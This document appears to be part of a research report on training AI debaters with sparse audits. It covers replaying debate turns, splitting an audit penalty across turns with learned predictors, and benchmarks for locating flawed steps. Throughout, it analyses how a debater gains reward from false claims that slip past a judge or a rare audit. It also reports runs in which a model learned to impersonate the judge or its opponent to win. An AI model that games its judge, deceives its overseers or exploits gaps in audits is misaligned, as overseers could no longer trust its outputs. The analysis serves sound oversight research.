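The players who finish the debate include Bob, so the effect of Alice's turn depends on how well Bob plays. Suppose Bob exposes the false claim with probability q. Once he has exposed it, the judge ignores it, and Alice gets the four votes out of eight that an honest reply would have won. On average, the claim then gains her

0.25 × (1 − q)

If Bob never catches the claim, replay gives it 0.25 more credit than an honest reply. If Bob always catches it, all eight versions end with four votes and the claim looks harmless. Training on the judge's votes would then neither encourage nor discourage it. If Bob later stopped refuting the claim, perhaps because Alice rarely made it, the claim would again get more credit than an honest reply. An audit would still penalize the claim if the auditor counts every false claim, but not if the auditor only checks whether the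 judge reached the right verdict.

A claim that looks harmless in training can still do damage if a developer deploys only Alice's first turn, because Bob won't be there to point out what is wrong with it.

Bob's skill changes during training. Kenton and colleagues played saved versions of Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later opponents. Later versions of Bob beat the same Alice more often over roughly the first 25% of training, and later versions of Alice did better against the same Bob up to about 40%. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which applies replay to research agents, keeps comparisons fair by holding the agent that finishes the branches fixed within each training batch. A developer could also play each version against several saved Bobs to check whether a claim is harmless only against the current one, but this would multiply the number of debates.

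### The cost in audits

Replaying each of Alice's three turns in eight versions produces 24 finished debates. If audits decide the rewards, a single transcript needs 24 audits. At an audit rate of one in 50, 24 audits would be enough for 1,200 ordinary debates. Prefix-then-diverge replays only one turn per question, so it would need eight audits, which is still as many as 400 ordinary debates receive.

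If the developer kept auditing one debate in 50 at random, there would be a 62% probability that none of the 24 branches is audited, in which case replay from turn 3 would favour the false claim because it wins more votes. Auditing every branch avoids this. It also removes the difficulty with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because versions with the false claim always have the lower rewards in a fully audited group.

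Sharing text between branches saves less than it seems to. According to *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a branch that starts partway through takes about half as much compute to generate as a full conversation, but its outcome still needs its own reward. With enough compute for eight full conversations, a developer could generate two trunks with six branches each, which would give 14 endings to audit instead of eight.

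An auditor can sometimes also reuse work across branches. Once it has established that empty lists do reach the function, it can apply that finding to every branch that repeats the false claim. For turn 5, a single check of turn 3 covers the claim in all eight branches. The 24 audits might then take much less work than 24 separate investigations, although any new claim in a branch would still need its own check.

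Another option is to replay only the transcripts that fail an audit. If the developer audits two out of 100 debates and finds about one failure, replaying that one adds 24 audits, for a total of 26, or 13 times as many as before. This makes sense mainly when the auditor can tell that Alice's answer is wrong but not where she went wrong.

Reusing branches from earlier updates would also save audits, but the model has changed since then. Li and colleagues tested this for search agents by comparing RTPO with a version that reused old continuations and applied a statistical correction. Fresh continuations gave more correct answers on three sets of questions, including 30 versus 24 out of 103 on one set, and slightly fewer on a fourth. The differences are small, but in a debate the old continuations would be out of date for both Alice and Bob.

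### A learned substitute for the auditor

One can avoid auditing every branch by training a model on past audits to predict whether a debate would fail one, then using it to score every branch. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* similarly uses a predictor to reduce the number of replays. The predictor assigns provisional credit to every decision, a budget determines which decisions are replayed, and the results of those replays correct the credit assigned to the rest.

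*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) gives a formula for such a correction and proves that it is unbiased. Applied to audits, it reads

corrected penalty = q + (Z / p) × (Y − q)

where q is now the predicted penalty, Y is the penalty that an audit would give (1 for a false claim and 0 otherwise), p is the probability of an audit, and Z is 1 if the audit takes place and 0 if not. If no audit takes place, Alice simply receives the predicted penalty. If one does, the correction is 50 times the predictor's error at an audit rate of one in 50.

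The corrected penalty is right on average however bad the predictor is, but its variance depends on the predictor's quality. For a given debate, the variance is 49 × (Y − q)². If the debate contains the false claim, a predictor that always predicts 0 leaves the variance at its original 49, while one that predicts 0.9 reduces it to 0.49. The same work shows that when checks are limited, they should be more likely where the predictor's expected error is large.

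This scheme is weak because training gives Alice an incentive to find false claims that the predictor misses. If the predictor gives a new kind of false claim a penalty of 0.05, the variance is about 44, and the developer again relies on rare, enormous penalties for the claims that training now favours. Omitting the correction would be worse, because such claims would go almost unpunished.

Kenton and colleagues' runs without Bob show how quickly a model can learn to exploit a fixed judge. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of Alice's answers included comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 60% almost all did. During training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. They also found that the rewards Alice earned by persuading a judge carried over to new questions better than those she earned for correct answers.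 They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to the question. Alice could likewise exploit a gap in the audit predictor in every debate.

Standard measures of fit may not reveal such a gap. The value networks that Kazemnejad and colleagues examined explained between 70% and 90% of the variation in outcomes, which would normally indicate a well-trained network, yet they barely beat chance at ranking next steps. A developer would have to test the predictor on different versions of the same turn and keep retraining it as Alice changes. At Alice's audit rate, 1,000 debates provide only 20 new audits for this, and about ten of them contain a false claim.

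## Dividing a transcript's penalty with a learned predictor

Replaying a debate from each turn requires many extra audits. A developer can instead train a model on transcripts that auditors have already checked and use it to estimate how much each turn contributed to a penalty. The auditor still sets the penalty, and the model only divides it among the turns.

### Return decomposition

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, developed this method, called return decomposition, for tasks in which the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. An episode's return is its total reward. They train a network to predict the return after every step, using only the episode so far. If R̂_t is the prediction after step t, and R̂_0 is zero, the credit for step t is

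c_t = R̂_t − R̂_(t−1)

The credits sum to R̂_T, the prediction at the end of the episode, because all the earlier predictions cancel. The predictor is rarely exact, so the method adds the difference between the actual return and R̂_T as an extra reward at the end, which makes the total always equal the original return.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two versions of a task strictly return-equivalent if every episode earns the same return in both. Moving rewards around within an episode keeps its return the same, so each policy's average return is unchanged and the best policy remains the best. The shaping theorem gives the same result, with the prediction as the potential.

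The condition restricts only the total, so putting the whole penalty on turn 1 satisfies it as well as putting it on the false claim. The ideal credit for a step is the true change in the expected return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that with ideal credits, the later credits average zero from any point in the episode, so training can score each step by its own credit alone.

In its simplest setting, PPO also credits each token with the change in the critic's prediction. RUDDER differs mainly in that it trains its predictor by ordinary regression on completed episodes, including saved ones, and passes the credits to the learning algorithm as rewards.

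The original experiments used three small artificial tasks and 52 Atari games. In one artificial task, an agent could defuse a bomb for a large but uncertain reward at the end, or walk away and collect small rewards immediately. In another, only the first two of 20 moves affected the return. RUDDER learned faster than every method it was compared with on all three tasks, and its lead grew as the delay got longer. The team designed these tasks to expose the weaknesses of the other methods, so the results show how RUDDER performs under favourable conditions.

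RUDDER learned faster than a PPO baseline on 32 of the Atari games and ended with higher scores on 29. If the two methods were equally good, RUDDER would still score higher on 29 or more games about a quarter of the time. The improvement was larger on four games that the team picked for their late rewards. In Bowling, where the score arrives at the end of the episode, the predictor credited the actions that steered the ball towards the pins.

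### Splitting Alice's penalty

Suppose training has already made Alice's false claim rarer, and it now appears in 10% of her debates. The developer trains a predictor only on audited transcripts to estimate the penalty a debate would receive in an audit. After turn 1, a good prediction is 10% of 50, or 5. In one audited debate, Alice makes the false claim in turn 3. The predictor has no access to the surrounding program, but the claim looks suspicious enough to raise its prediction to 45. When Alice restates her conclusion in turn 5, the prediction rises to 50.

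| Turn | Speaker | Predicted penalty after the turn | Share of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Bob | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Alice | 45 | 40 |
| 4 | Bob | 45 | 0 |
| 5 | Alice | 50 | 5 |
| 6 | Bob | 50 | 0 |

The shares add up to 50, the audit's penalty. The 5 in turn 1 doesn't depend on how Alice opened the debate, because any opening on this question would have received it. If the developer starts from the prediction for the question alone, which is also 5, turn 1 receives 0 and the 5 acts as a baseline.

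The split puts more of the training pressure on the false claim. The claim's 30 tokens receive 2.5% of the total pressure under the transcript-level penalty and 6% under the split in the table. The split also reduces noise. If all of Alice's tokens are about equally noisy, the noise from an audited transcript depends on the sum of the squared penalties on her three turns, which falls from 7,500 to 1,650. But the split doesn't make audits more frequent, so the penalty still arrives in only one debate out of 50.

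These gains depend on crediting each turn only with its own share. Under reward-to-go, turn 1 would also receive the later shares, for a total of 5 + 40 + 5 = 50, as before. Turn 3 would receive 45 and turn 5 would receive 5. A developer who wants to protect turn 1 has to trust the predictor enough to ignore the later shares. As a compromise, Arjona-Medina and colleagues estimate the average of the later rewards and add it to each step's own credit, but this requires a second estimate from the same data.

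### When the predictor learns a style

Now suppose the predictor has learned that long derivations tend to fail audits. Alice opens with a line-by-line walk-through, and the prediction jumps to 30 after turn 1, although walk-throughs lead to the false claim no more often than her other openings do. The predictions for the same debate are 30, 30, 45, 45, 50 and 50, so the turns receive 30, 0, 15, 0, 5 and 0. The accurate walk-through in turn 1 receives twice as much as the false claim in turn 3. The shares still add up to 50, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake.

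In an audited debate where Alice opens with a walk-through and then replies honestly, the prediction falls from 30 to zero after turn 3. Turn 1 still receives a penalty of 30, and turn 3 a refund of 30. If training credits each turn only with its own share, every audited walk-through is penalized 30 instead of the correct 5. At an audit rate of one in 50, the excess of 25 averages 0.5 per debate, twice what the false claim gains from the judge, so Alice learns to stop writing walk-throughs. Under reward-to-go, the refund would also reach turn 1 and the average would be correct, but the noise would return.

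This error does less harm to turn 3 itself. With the good predictor, an honest reply receives a refund of 5 and the false claim a penalty of 40. With the poor predictor, the refund is 30 and the penalty is 15. The gap is 45 in both cases because both replies start from the same prediction, and a baseline for turn 3 removes the error. Training would still discourage the false claim, but it would also discourage walk-throughs.

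A predictor can easily make such an error. A few failed transcripts may share a style by chance, and surface features of the text may be the best evidence available, because the fact that would expose the false claim is in a program the predictor has no access to. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn of a related problem they call spurious rewards. If the expected return does not change at a step, any credit for that step is an error, and a network that makes a fresh prediction at every step produces many such errors. The researchers used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, partly because its prediction tends to stay the same unless something relevant happens.

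The prediction can also rise too late. If turn 5 repeats the false claim more bluntly, the predictor may raise its estimate only then, and turn 5 would receive most of the penalty. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a similar problem in games, where a later state already contains the consequences of an early action, so the network can predict the return without crediting the action that caused it. They feed the network the differences between consecutive states to prevent this.

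If the predictor misses the claim, its estimate stays at 5 and the remaining 45 becomes the correction at the end of the debate, so Alice's closing turn is penalized for a mistake in turn 3. The developer could instead spread the 45 evenly over all her tokens, as with an ordinary transcript-level penalty. Either way, Alice still receives the full penalty of 50 after an audit. Using a predictor to divide penalties is therefore safer than using it in place of the auditor.

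Even an accurate prediction does not measure what a turn caused. Alice might open vaguely because she has no good answer prepared. The predictor would correctly raise its penalty estimate after turn 1, but a clearer opening would not have given her an answer. Zhang classes credit from learned predictors as a proxy, which can be useful in training but needs checking against real continuations before anyone treats it as a causal effect. Replaying a few debates from turn 1 and auditing every branch would provide that check.

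### Other ways to divide a total

The simplest alternative, equal splitting, needs no predictor. It gives every step in an episode the same share of the return, then averages each step's share over all the episodes in which that step occurs. This works if useful steps occur more often in good episodes than in bad ones. In a debate, few sentences recur word for word, so most averages would cover a single transcript, and the result would be the transcript-level penalty again.

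Another approach gives each step a score and trains the scores to add up to the return, by minimizing the squared difference between their sum and the return. This assumes that the return is a sum of separate contributions, as it is when a robot's reward is the distance it has run. Alice's penalty is a flat 50 whether she makes one false claim or two, but if each false claim had a fixed score of 50, two would add up to 100. The assumption fits better if the developer applies a separate penalty for each false claim, or if a claim's score can depend on the text before it.

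The second option makes the problem harder to solve, because many different scores then fit the same totals. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, point out that episodes supply far fewer totals than there are steps to score, so a model can match every total and still give scores that are useless for training. Their method, randomized return decomposition, samples K of an episode's T steps, adds up their scores, multiplies by T/K and compares the result with the return. They prove that this adds an extra term to the squared error,

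T² × V × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1))

where V is the variance of the scores within the episode. With K equal to T, the extra term is zero and the method is ordinary least squares. With K equal to 1, it reduces to equal splitting.

For Alice's debate, the extra term favours the wrong answer. Suppose the method samples three turns at a time from the split 5, 0, 40, 0, 5, 0. Turns 1, 3 and 5 add up to 50, which the method doubles to 100, and turns 2, 4 and 6 give zero, so both estimates miss the true penalty by 50. An equal split of 8.3 per turn would give the correct total for every sample. The formula adds a loss of 1,480 for the concentrated split and none for the equal one. The method therefore prefers credit spread smoothly over an episode, even though the credit for a single false claim should be concentrated in one place.

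Ren and colleagues tested simulated robots that ran for up to 1,000 steps and received their total reward at the end. Randomized return decomposition generally beat both RUDDER and equal splitting over 30 runs per task, and it beat a version without the extra term on most tasks. Smooth credit works best in tasks like these, where a running robot earns a little reward on almost every step.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. A player's share is the average amount the player adds to the winnings, taken over every possible order in which the players could join the team. The shares add up to the total, players who contribute equally receive equal shares, and a player who never changes the result receives nothing. Suppose Alice makes the false claim in turn 3 and again in turn 5, and either turn alone would have earned the penalty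 of 50. Return decomposition gives turn 3 the full 50 and turn 5 nothing, because the prediction has already reached its maximum after turn 3. Shapley values give each turn 25.

The Shapley calculation requires the penalty for every subset of steps. Three turns have eight subsets, but 40 steps of 30 tokens each have about a trillion. Zhang describes SCAR, which estimates the values for segments of a model's reasoning from a sample of subsets. The Shapley calculation also assumes that a transcript with missing parts still makes sense. Without turn 3, Alice's turn 5 would answer an objection to a reply she never gave, and neither an auditor nor a predictor trained on whole debates would judge it reliably. SHARP applies Shapley-style credit to teams of models. Its reported average gains are 23.7% over single-agent baselines and 14.1% over multi-agent ones, but its reward also includes the team's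 overall result and a term for tool use, so it is unclear how much the Shapley part contributed.

### Implicit step rewards

Some audits are better at ranking transcripts than at scoring them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, propose iStar, which learns credits from rankings alone. The model makes eight attempts at a task, and the final outcomes sort them into good and bad. A second copy of the model then trains, by a multi-turn version of DPO, to make the good transcripts more likely and the bad ones less likely. The reward for a step is

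β × log (probability under the trained copy / probability under the old model)

where β is 0.05. If training the copy makes a turn a tenth as likely as before, that turn's reward is 0.05 × log 0.1, or about −0.12. The method assumes that the chance of one transcript ranking above another depends on the difference between their summed step rewards. The sum doesn't have to equal the original return, so return equivalence does not hold. Liu and colleagues therefore keep the outcome reward. They compute one advantage from the outcomes and another from the step rewards, then add the two.

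A debater's opponent can reply in different ways, which complicates the meaning of this ratio. Earlier work had shown that the ratio between a model after reinforcement learning and the reference model it started from gives each token's reward when the environment is predictable. In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) show that this no longer holds when replies are random, and they prove that the ratio then gives the token's advantage over the average choice at that point. The advantage is more useful for dividing a penalty. The proof assumes that the trained model is already optimal for its reward. A copy trained on a handful of ranked debates is far from optimal, so the result supports the general approach more than iStar's particular scores.

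### Results on language models

The closest language-model version of return decomposition is Stepwise Progress Attribution (SPA). *SPA-RL* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2025) tested it on simulated household tasks and online shopping. The researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on expert demonstrations and had it attempt each training task ten times. They then trained a predictor on these attempts to score each step so that the scores added up to the final reward. During reinforcement learning, each step's reward was its score, plus 0.5 if the environment could carry out the action.

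The table compares SPA and iStar with the same training algorithm without step credits. The iStar figures are averages over three runs.

| Method | Test | Without step credit | With step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | ALFWorld household tasks | 73.9% (PPO) | 79.1% |
| iStar | WebShop | 77.4% (RLOO) | 86.5% |
| iStar | VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 86.3% (RLOO) | 91.7% |
| iStar | SOTOPIA, hard conversations with itself | 7.92 out of 10 (GRPO) | 8.06 |
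| iStar | SOTOPIA, hard conversations with GPT-4o | 6.68 out of 10 (GRPO) | 7.16 |

RLOO resembles GRPO but leaves each response out of its own baseline. GRPO scored 70.9% on ALFWorld and 80.1% on WebShop.

The learned division contributes less to SPA's result than the table suggests. The standard ALFWorld test has 134 unseen tasks, which puts PPO at 99 solved and SPA at 106. SPA solved 104 without the bonus for workable actions and also 104 with the bonus but without the learned scores, so adding the learned division to the bonus gained two tasks. The bonus also breaks return equivalence, because an agent can increase its return by taking more workable actions.

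In the SPA experiment, dividing the final reward equally among the steps did no better than plain PPO, as one would expect if an equal split carries no information about which step mattered. SPA's advantage over PPO reached 25% on tasks that took 25 to 29 steps, but SPA did worse than PPO on tasks that took fewer than five. Alice has only three turns, so dividing the penalty by turn may gain little unless the debates are longer or the predictor scores individual claims.

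iStar has stronger evidence, though its lead over the best rival on WebShop is small. That rival, GiGPO, compares steps that start from identical states and scored 84.1%, with a spread between runs larger than the gap. SOTOPIA is the test most like a debate. Two models with private goals hold a conversation, and GPT-4o rates how well each achieved its goal. Liu and colleagues describe the improvements there as 14% and 48%, but these are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or about 2% and 7%. The smaller one is close to the variation between runs.

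In a single-run comparison on WebShop, iStar reached 89.1%, compared with 81.3% for adding the step rewards directly to the outcome reward and 82.0% for scoring each token instead of each step. Liu and colleagues think the separate outcome advantage prevents the model from collecting step rewards in attempts that fail. In a debate, this advantage would also keep some of the penalty on every token Alice wrote.

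Two methods avoid training a predictor. *T2SPO* (2026) estimates an agent's progress by comparing its steps with saved successful attempts, using a frozen general-purpose regression model. It reports higher success rates than GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop. In a debate, most apparent successes are unaudited wins, some of which contain false claims, so only transcripts that had passed an audit would be safe to save. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) probes a model partway through a mathematics solution to measure how confident and correct its answer would be at that point. The correctness probe currently requires structured answers, so it does not apply to free-form argument.

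### How many failures the audits supply

For every result in the table, the outcome of each training attempt was known. When audits are rare, most outcomes are unknown. Auditing one in 50 of 100,000 debates yields 2,000 audited transcripts. The number of failures among them depends on how often Alice makes false claims. The figures below assume that the auditors catch every one.

| Share of debates with a false claim | Failures in 2,000 audits |
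|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 10% | 200 |
| 5% | 100 |
| 1% | 20 |

At a failure rate of 5%, which is a reasonable middle case, 100,000 debates give the predictor 100 failures. If the auditors missed half of the false claims, it would have 50, and the other 50 transcripts would enter the training data with the wrong label. Failures also become rarer as training succeeds, and once false claims are down to 1%, the same number of debates yields only 20.

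A setup like SPA's, with ten known outcomes per question, would take 500 debates per question, so 100,000 debates would cover only 200 questions. At a failure rate of 5%, about 60% of those questions would have no known failure. iStar needs at least one good and one bad transcript in the same group. In a group of eight debates, the chance that the audits find both a failure and a pass is about one in 1,000, so only about 12 of the 12,500 groups in 100,000 debates would be usable. The developer would have to save failed transcripts and pair them with later passes on the same question.

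With so few failures, the predictor also learns broad features such as style and length more easily than it learns to recognise specific errors. Suppose half of Alice's debates use a walk-through and half don't, so that each style has 1,000 audits. At a failure rate of about 5%, the developer can measure the difference in failure rate between the two styles to within about one percentage point. But a particular false claim about a particular program may appear only once among the 100 failures, so the predictor has little chance of learning what is wrong with it. Starting from a pretrained language model, as SPA and iStar do, helps because such a model already has some ability to recognise a dubious claim, but it still cannot check a program that is missing from the transcript.

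The predictor could learn more from the same number of audits in several ways. RUDDER keeps episodes with surprising rewards in a buffer and trains on them more often. Doing the same here would help the predictor learn more from each failure, though Alice's current arguments may no longer resemble the saved ones. The developer could also do most of the audits early, while false claims are common, since 200 audits at a 50% failure rate find as many failures as 2,000 at 5%. Auditing the most suspicious debates would also find more failures, but the predictor would then overestimate the penalty for ordinary debates unless the developer corrected for the unusual sample.

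The predictor's value also depends on what the auditor reports. If the auditor only finds that Alice's final answer is wrong, the predictor must learn from the totals alone how to divide the penalty. If the auditor identifies the false sentence, the developer can apply the penalty to it directly, so the predictor isn't needed for audited debates.

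## How accurately people and models find the flawed step

Penalizing a single sentence helps only if the auditor has picked the right one. A locator is any person, model or program that identifies the flawed step. Researchers have tested locators on mathematical solutions and on long records of AI agents' work, and found that accuracy varies widely.

### The earliest error and the decisive error

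The earliest error is the first wrong step. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome. The two can differ even in a short argument. Suppose someone calculates how many square tiles, half a metre on each side, cover a floor of 6 metres by 4.

1. The perimeter of the floor is 22 metres.
2. Its area is 24 square metres.
3. Each tile covers half a square metre.
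4. The floor therefore needs 48 tiles.

Step 1 is the earliest error, since the perimeter is 20 metres, but no later step depends on the perimeter. Step 3 is the decisive error, because a tile covers a quarter of a square metre and correcting this leads to the right answer, 96. Step 4's conclusion is false but follows correctly from step 3.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give a formal version for teams of AI agents. Let Z(τ) be 1 if transcript τ ends in failure and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ^(t) be the transcript after someone corrects the mistake at step t. The mistake is decisive if

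Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(t)) = 0

Several mistakes can pass this test, so the definition selects the earliest one that does. For example, changing 48 to 96 in step 4 would also fix the tile argument.

Which step counts as decisive depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues leave the earlier steps alone and adjust the later ones "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make step 1 decisive as well, because an argument with every step from 1 onwards corrected ends in 96. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the rest of the transcript continue from the corrected step, which leaves step 3 as the decisive error.

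A developer who audits debates also has to choose the outcome used to determine whether a step is decisive. If the outcome is the judge's verdict, a false claim that wins no votes is never decisive. If the outcome is whether the transcript passes the audit, and Alice makes two unrelated false claims, correcting only one leaves a transcript that still fails, so neither claim is decisive on its own. Neither definition gives the developer the full list of wrong steps needed to penalize every falsehood.

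### Mathematics

*PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions that twelve open models wrote to problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. The model under test must give the number of the earliest wrong step or report that every step is right. Zheng and colleagues chose the earliest error because steps after an error are hard to judge. If a step finds that x is 2 when it should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but rely on the wrong value.

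Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics labelled the solutions after passing an exam. They hesitated so often over the harder problems that the team gave them reference solutions. Three experts labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The team kept a solution only if three experts gave it the same label, and discarded about 30%.

Even among the solutions kept in ProcessBench, the experts agreed less often on where a flawed solution fails than on whether a correct solution is correct. On school arithmetic, the first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the correct solutions and 66.7% of the flawed ones. On the hardest olympiad problems, the figures were 80.1% and 47.8%. The team discarded solutions the experts could not agree on, so a ProcessBench score probably overstates how well a model would locate errors in general.

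The labels also showed that 3.5% of the solutions to school problems with correct final answers contained an error, compared with 51.8% for the hardest problems. An audit that checked only the final answer would pass all of these flawed solutions.

Zheng and colleagues scored models by combining their accuracy on flawed solutions with their accuracy on correct ones, so a model could not do well by marking every solution as flawed. In 2024, most models trained to score steps did badly on problems harder than those they had trained on, and suitably prompted general models did better. The best open model roughly matched GPT-4o but scored below o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

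A reference solution also helps models less than one might expect. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, asked six models to find the first wrong step in flawed solutions to school problems and harder competition problems, and varied how much the models could see. The table gives the best model's accuracy in each setting.

| What the model sees | School problems | Competition problems |
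|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a random step) | 18.3% | 9.5% |
| The problem and the flawed solution | 54.9% | 42.5% |
| The same, with the reference solution | 64.1% | 49.7% |
| The same, with a corrected version of the flawed solution | 64.8% | 51.1% |

The steps of a reference solution often don't line up with those of the flawed one because the two solve the problem differently. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model rewrite the reference to follow the flawed solution as closely as possible, then compare the two. This helped weaker models most. The accuracy of one model with 70 billion parameters rose from 49.5% to 61.3% on school problems.

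Across all the models, solving a problem correctly was only weakly related to finding the error in someone else's solution. A Qwen model trained for mathematics fell from 45.0% to 19.1% accuracy on school problems when it worked from its own corrected versions of the solutions. In these versions it often left the original mistake in place and invented later steps that reached the reference answer.

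### Long transcripts of agents at work

Debates are closer to the transcripts in Who&When, the test that Zhang and colleagues built. It contains 184 failed attempts by teams of AI agents to answer questions that require web searches, files or code. A program assembled most of the teams, and their transcripts have at most ten messages. The other transcripts come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and have up to 130 messages. A step in Who&When is one agent's whole message, so it corresponds to a turn in a debate rather than a single claim.

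Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the decisive errors, or about 27 minutes per transcript. They marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain and settled those by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the same errors in three ways. It read the whole transcript at once, read it message by message and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose the half it judged to contain the error. On the hand-built transcripts, when GPT-4o did not have the correct answer, it did best reading message by message. It found the decisive step in 8.77% of them, or about five transcripts, against roughly two for random guessing. When it used the whole transcript to name the agent and then searched only that agent's messages, it reached 12.28%. The reasoning model o1, used in place of GPT-4o, reached 13.79%.

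A model that reads message by message is more likely to stop too early on longer transcripts. In the hand-built transcripts, an average of about 15 messages come before the decisive one. If a model wrongly objects to 5% of sound messages, it has a 54% chance of stopping before it reaches the decisive one. Reading everything at once avoids this, but GPT-4o then picked the exact message only 4% of the time, though it came within five messages 43% of the time. On the longest transcripts, of 93 to 130 messages, the accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero.

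### Results from 2026

Better models have improved these figures much. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) tested five recent commercial models with simple prompts. The models found the decisive step between 25% and 39% of the time on hand-built transcripts, and between 43% and 52% of the time on the short, automatically generated ones.

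Liao, Zhai and colleagues improved the procedure instead of the model. Their method, EMFA, starts at the message where the failure becomes visible and traces backwards through the messages that supplied its information. It then works forwards, marking where each error entered, spread or disappeared, and separately looks for loops in which agents keep repeating a failed action. This leaves at most four candidates, and a model judges which correction would have saved the attempt. With GPT-4o, EMFA found the decisive step in 32.8% of 58 hand-built transcripts, two more transcripts than the best earlier method. It scored lower with three newer open models, possibly because its prompts suit GPT-4o.

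The table compares accuracy at naming the responsible agent with accuracy at naming the decisive step.

| Locator | Hand-built, agent | Hand-built, step | Generated, agent | Generated, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, whole transcript | 53% | 4% | 51% | 14% |
| GPT-4o, message by message | 33% | 9% | 26% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 25% | 62% | 51% |
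| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 39% | 62% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 36% | 67% | 51% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |

Naming the agent at fault is much easier than finding the flawed step, especially in long transcripts, because a handful of agents write all the messages and some fail far more often than others. This is of little use in a debate, because when an audit finds a false claim in one of Alice's turns, the developer already knows that Alice is responsible. A transcript-level penalty uses that knowledge, and narrowing the penalty further requires identifying the step accurately.

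Judging by their percentages, the commercial models were tested on about 28 hand-built transcripts, so each transcript counts for 3.6 percentage points and the two Claude models differ by a single transcript. The generated transcripts also look easier than they are, because a random guess is right 19% of the time.

#### Length

Accuracy falls less steeply with transcript length than it did in 2025. Liao, Zhai and colleagues divided the hand-built transcripts into six groups by length, from 5 to 130 messages, and report that EMFA's step accuracy held up fairly well across them. Each group has only nine to eleven transcripts, and accuracy at naming the agent dropped in some groups of longer transcripts. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, also found that their method, AgentLocate, stayed ahead on long hand-built transcripts while other methods got worse. Alice's six-turn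 debate is near the short end of this range. Finding one 30-token claim among the 40 or so in her three turns is a finer task than choosing a message, and none of these tests covers it.

#### Locators that need no step labels

Labels for individual steps are expensive, so some methods do without them. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOAP, which learns from transcripts known to have failed, without labels for where they went wrong.

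1. A frozen language model reads each transcript, and SOAP records the model's internal representation of every step.
2. SOAP finds the main directions in which these representations vary. Most steps are sound even in a failed transcript, so the directions mostly describe normal behaviour.
3. Each step gets a score that rises as the step fits a chosen band of those directions less well.
4. SOAP uses the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each word draws on earlier ones, to estimate which earlier steps a later step relied on. It then passes part of the later step's score back to them.

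With a 9-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the decisive step in 34.5% of hand-built transcripts and 47.6% of generated ones, about as often as the commercial models. Passing scores back raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the generated transcripts, but by only about a point on the hand-built ones. Across three other sets of transcripts, accuracy ranged from 23% to 62%. SOAP still relies on some labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labelled transcripts to choose its settings. They needed few transcripts overall, and six unlabelled failures were nearly enough for the hand-built system.

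AgentLocate also trains without expert labels. One model proposes the decisive step, three differently prompted copies review the proposal, and the first model then trains on their verdicts. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 38.1% accuracy on the generated transcripts, higher than the same model trained directly on the experts' labels.

Small models struggle partly because they have trouble putting an answer into words. Zheng, Wu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven models with at most 7 billion parameters. On hand-built transcripts, the classifiers found the decisive step 18% to 29% of the time, compared with 4% to 18% for the best prompts. But training the classifiers requires step labels.

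### Judges who reject an argument for the wrong reason

Most debate experiments count how often the judge reaches the right verdict. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge can reject a flawed argument without noticing the flaw. Counting correct verdicts therefore can't distinguish a debater who exposes real errors from one who wins with a plausible but wrong objection.

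FindTheFlaws consists of five sets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics and science, programming, law and surgery, and the constructed language Lojban. Experts confirmed that the solutions were correct or identified their errors. Recchia and colleagues have so far tested models only as critics of finished solutions, so there is still no measurement of how often a judge in a live debate names the true flaw.

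The critics often recognised that a solution was flawed but could not name the error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at separating flawed solutions from correct ones, but clearly worse at naming the error. The table shows how often the best model named the error.

| Material | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
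| Theorem-based problems | 87% | 91% (o3 with a correct solution) |
| Graduate science questions | 69% | 79% (o3 with a correct solution) |
| Flawed arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% (expert) |
| Flawed arguments that still reach the right verdict on the program | 40% | 26% (expert) |

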